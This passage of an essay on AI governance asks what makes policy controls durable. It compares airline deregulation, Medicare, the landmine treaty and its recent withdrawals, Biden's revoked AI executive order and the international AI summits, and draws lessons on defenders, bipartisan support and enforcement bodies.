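The argument about durability depended on the assumption that leaders gain a stake in a rule only by helping to make it. Airlines founded after Congress deregulated the industry in 1978 are a counterexample, because they came to depend on a law written before they existed. Patashnik also argues that deregulation lasted partly because some of the businesses that had benefited most from the old rules collapsed.

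An existing company can also come to defend a rule it opposed, as the large textile firms may have done with the cotton-dust limits. Suppose a proposed law requires every AI developer to build a secure testing laboratory for $100 million. A developer without one has good reason to lobby against the bill. If the law passes anyway and the developer builds the laboratory, running it costs $10 million a year. Repeal would save that money, but new rivals could then enter the market without a laboratory, costing the developer $30 million a year in lost profit. The developer is therefore now $20 million a year better off if the law stays.

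Companies that help write a law can ask for softer wording in return for their support. Once the law has passed, they have less to bargain with, and the government can win their support through the law's effects. But a government that waits until then has to get the bill through without them.

Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, shows how this can work. The American Medical Association had fought it for years before it passed in 1965. President Johnson then invited the association's leaders to what they thought was a press conference about the Vietnam War. When a reporter asked whether doctors would boycott Medicare, Johnson told their most senior representative to answer, and he said they had "every intention of obeying the new law". Patashnik and Zelizer think Johnson was confident because he expected older people to defend their benefits and the public to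 turn on any doctor who refused to treat them. The government's concession to doctors, paying them their usual fees, also helped.

An AI safety law could create its own supporters among auditors, insurers and companies that sell security tools. But these businesses would defend whatever brings them customers. If Illinois's mandatory audits became routine and missed the real dangers, the auditors might still lobby to keep them unchanged.

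### The landmine treaty

In the early 1990s, antipersonnel mines were killing and maiming thousands of civilians a year, often long after the fighting had ended. Six charities and human rights groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and it grew into a coalition of more than a thousand organisations. Meanwhile, governments were negotiating in a forum that required consensus, so any country could block a ban. In 1996 those talks produced only modest restrictions.

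In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every willing government to return to Ottawa in 14 months and sign a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines. Norway, Austria, South Africa and other middle-sized states helped organise the negotiations. The United States joined late and asked for an exception for Korea and a long delay before the United States had to comply. When the other delegations refused, it withdrew. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty without the United States, Russia or China.

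Mine manufacturers had no say in the text of the mine ban. Campaigners, surgeons and people who cleared mines supplied most of the expertise, and governments needed little technical help from industry because the weapon was simple and they intended to ban it completely. Policy leaders were essential, but not business leaders or the policy leaders of the three most powerful military states.

The treaty achieved a lot on those terms. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) now counts 15 outside the treaty that still make them or have not ruled out making them. Even the United States, which never joined, almost entirely stopped using them after the 1991 Gulf War. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013.

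Casualties have since risen again, to at least 6,929 in 2025, the most since 2020. Civilians made up 84% of them. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, two countries that never joined the treaty and together had half of the world's recorded casualties. Afghanistan, the worst-affected member, had almost 500, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

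The latest rise in casualties is weak evidence that the treaty is failing. The Straits Times' *Landmine casualties globally hit 4-year high as states exit ban treaty* (2025) gives 1,945 deaths and 4,325 injuries for 2024, so the total has since grown by about 660. Syria accounts for at least 530 of that increase. Its count rose by more than half because people were returning to land that armies had mined years before. Myanmar's count was lower than in 2024.

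The withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty are better evidence that it is in trouble. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August. They were the first countries to leave, and all five said Russia had made their region more dangerous. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, more than a quarter of the number that all members have destroyed, and Finland intends to start making a million in 2028. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during its war with Russia, and it has since made and used mines. The treaty doesn't allow suspension, so Ukraine is breaking it by making and using them. With Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joining, 162 countries remain bound.

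### Did the absent powers cause the erosion?

The five countries withdrew after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and used mines extensively there. Russia's absence from the treaty alone can't explain the withdrawals, because Russia was already outside it when the five joined, Finland and Poland as late as 2012. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty.

Russian membership in the mine ban might have helped if it had led Russia to destroy its stockpile years before the war. But Russia broke its 1994 promise to respect Ukraine's borders, so it might have broken a promise about mines too. Ukraine did join, and the pressure of war led it to break the ban. The threat of invasion is therefore the most likely cause of the ban's erosion, though Russian membership might have made that threat slightly less alarming.

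The United States contributed in a smaller way, and China seems to have played no part. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) records that the United States sent Ukraine antipersonnel mines in late 2024. The Trump administration later reversed earlier limits on using them. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes evidence that American forces may have dropped mines in Iran in March 2026, though these appear to have been anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty doesn't ban. Such decisions make mines look more acceptable, but the five departing governments would have worried about Russia anyway.

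If the campaigners had waited for the great powers, there would probably have been no landmine ban, or one with exceptions for the borders where armies most wanted mines. No country withdrew for about 26 years, and more than 95% of the members have stayed. Going ahead without the great powers would be harder for an AI treaty. Each of 160 countries can destroy its own mines, but a ban on dangerous AI training would achieve little without the United States and China, where most frontier developers work.

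### The executive order that lasted 15 months

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, after 15 companies had made voluntary pledges and officials had consulted researchers and campaigners. The order told companies to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, along with the results of their safety tests. It also called for standards, and more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations later joined a government consortium to advise on them. Leaders in technology, policy, academia and business therefore all took part, mostly as advisers.

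Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised to do so in their platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, and few people had a reason to defend this one. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but never finished them, so companies had done little to adapt to the reporting requirement.

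The export controls on AI chips, which Nvidia opposed, survived the same change of president. Like the order on AI safety, they rested on executive decisions, so legal form can't explain why they lasted and the order didn't. Politicians in both parties wanted to limit China's access to chips, whereas the order had become associated with one party. Support from the president's opponents probably did more to make a policy last than support from the industry.

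Some of the work continued after the order ended. The government's testing institute continued under a new name, CAISI, and kept its voluntary agreements with developers. California's law uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration has returned to reviewing models before release, though only after several alarming incidents. Broad participation may have preserved some expertise and ideas, but it didn't keep the rule in force.

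### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The international AI summits also gathered all four groups. Ministers, company executives and academics attended each one, but the purpose of the summits changed within three years.

| Summit | Main focus | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Dangers from the most advanced models | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised a risk of "catastrophic" harm |
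| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, alongside innovation and inclusion | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks |
| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, jobs and AI in the public interest | About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Economic development and wider access to AI | Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration |

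The summits' names changed too, from the AI Safety Summit in Britain to the AI Action Summit in France and the AI Impact Summit in India. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". India had good reason to care about access to AI, since most of the world's people live in countries that don't build frontier models. But the agenda in New Delhi included little about agreeing on limits for dangerous models.

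Participation can't explain the change, because the same kinds of leaders came to each summit. The host government chose the topics, and the most powerful governments decided how much they would agree to. The summits had no permanent secretariat that could have held later hosts to the original aim.

The AI summits' most durable results were those that gained their own staff or legal backing. At the Bletchley Park summit, Britain announced an institute to test AI models, which still does so with a government budget. The summit also commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, led by Yoshua Bengio, which published its second full edition in February 2026. In Seoul, companies promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. That promise depended on each company's resolve, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The duty to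 publish a safety framework has lasted better because California made it law.

### Elites and mass movements

Many people working to prevent an AI catastrophe have relied on access to powerful people. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe a community that began with researchers and a few wealthy donors and treated AI risk mainly as a technical problem. Environmentalists and animal welfare campaigners presented their causes as social problems early on, which gave ordinary people something to do. Someone can eat less meat or join a protest without a degree, but most people can't contribute to research on aligning AI models.

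The elite approach has had successes. Its proponents knew the founders of the main AI companies, and the chief executives of nearly all the leading developers signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Campos and Schiff compare these relationships to environmentalists and oil executives being close friends. The friendships help researchers learn what companies are doing, but they can discourage donors from funding campaigns that the companies would see as hostile. Dependence on a few donors is another weakness. When Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business collapsed in 2022, organisations that relied on his money suddenly lost it.

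Campaigners can combine the two approaches. Campos and Schiff describe how Henry Spira, who campaigned against cruelty to animals, threatened companies such as Revlon and McDonald's with hostile advertisements and demonstrations while talking regularly to their employees. He used public pressure to gain bargaining power and private conversations to turn it into specific changes. Similarly, the landmine campaign had members worldwide and famous supporters such as Princess Diana, who walked through a minefield in Angola in January 1997, while a small group of diplomats and specialists worked on the treaty text.

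Campos and Schiff suggest that AI campaigners should learn from the environmental, civil rights and gay rights movements. All three won a great deal, so studying them can't show how often mass movements fail. Campos and Schiff also acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether radical activists help or harm moderate ones. They wrote the chapter before the November 2026 votes on data centres, which showed that AI can now mobilise large numbers of people, though many of them were worried about something other than catastrophe.

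Public support also has limited effect once a government feels threatened. Five countries left the landmine treaty even though at least 80,000 Europeans signed a petition against leaving and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed concern.

### What lasting controls have in common

These cases differ in who had a reason to defend each measure and in how easily a government could escape it.

| Measure | Who had a stake in keeping it | What it took to undo or escape it | What happened |
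|---|---|---|---|
| Airline deregulation | New airlines and companies with new route networks | A new law and a new agency | It has lasted since 1978 |
| 1986 tax reform | Millions of taxpayers, each with a little to lose | Small changes in later tax bills | More than 15,000 changes by 2005 |
| 2022 climate law | Clean-energy companies, many still building | One party's votes for a budget bill | Congress cancelled most grants and loans after three years |
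| Landmine treaty | Campaigners and affected communities | Six months' notice in peacetime | 162 members remain, after five withdrawals |
| 2023 AI order | Few companies or voters | A president's signature | Trump revoked it after 15 months |

Lasting controls usually have organised defenders who would lose something if the control ended. These defenders can be companies, such as airlines and the makers of substitutes for ozone-destroying gases, or members of the public, as with Medicare. Support from several political parties seems to matter at least as much, because the control can then survive a change of government.

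Controls are also more likely to last if undoing them is slow and visible. A legislator can slip a tax break into a long bill, but nobody could quietly recreate the Civil Aeronautics Board. But a control may still fail if it becomes too hard to obey, even if its members can't leave. The landmine treaty doesn't let a country complete its withdrawal during an armed conflict, so Ukraine couldn't legally leave and broke the rules instead.

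Controls that depend on regular work also need a body with the staff and money to do it. Britain's institute kept testing models after the summit agendas had shifted to other subjects, but nobody was responsible for enforcing the promises companies made in Seoul.

Finally, a control has to cover new versions of the technology. The 1997 landmine treaty defines a mine by what it does, which is explode when a person comes near or touches it. The treaty therefore covers the 3D-printed mines that Ukrainian drones now drop, although nobody had planned for them. A limit of 10²⁶ computing operations could become outdated much sooner if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing.
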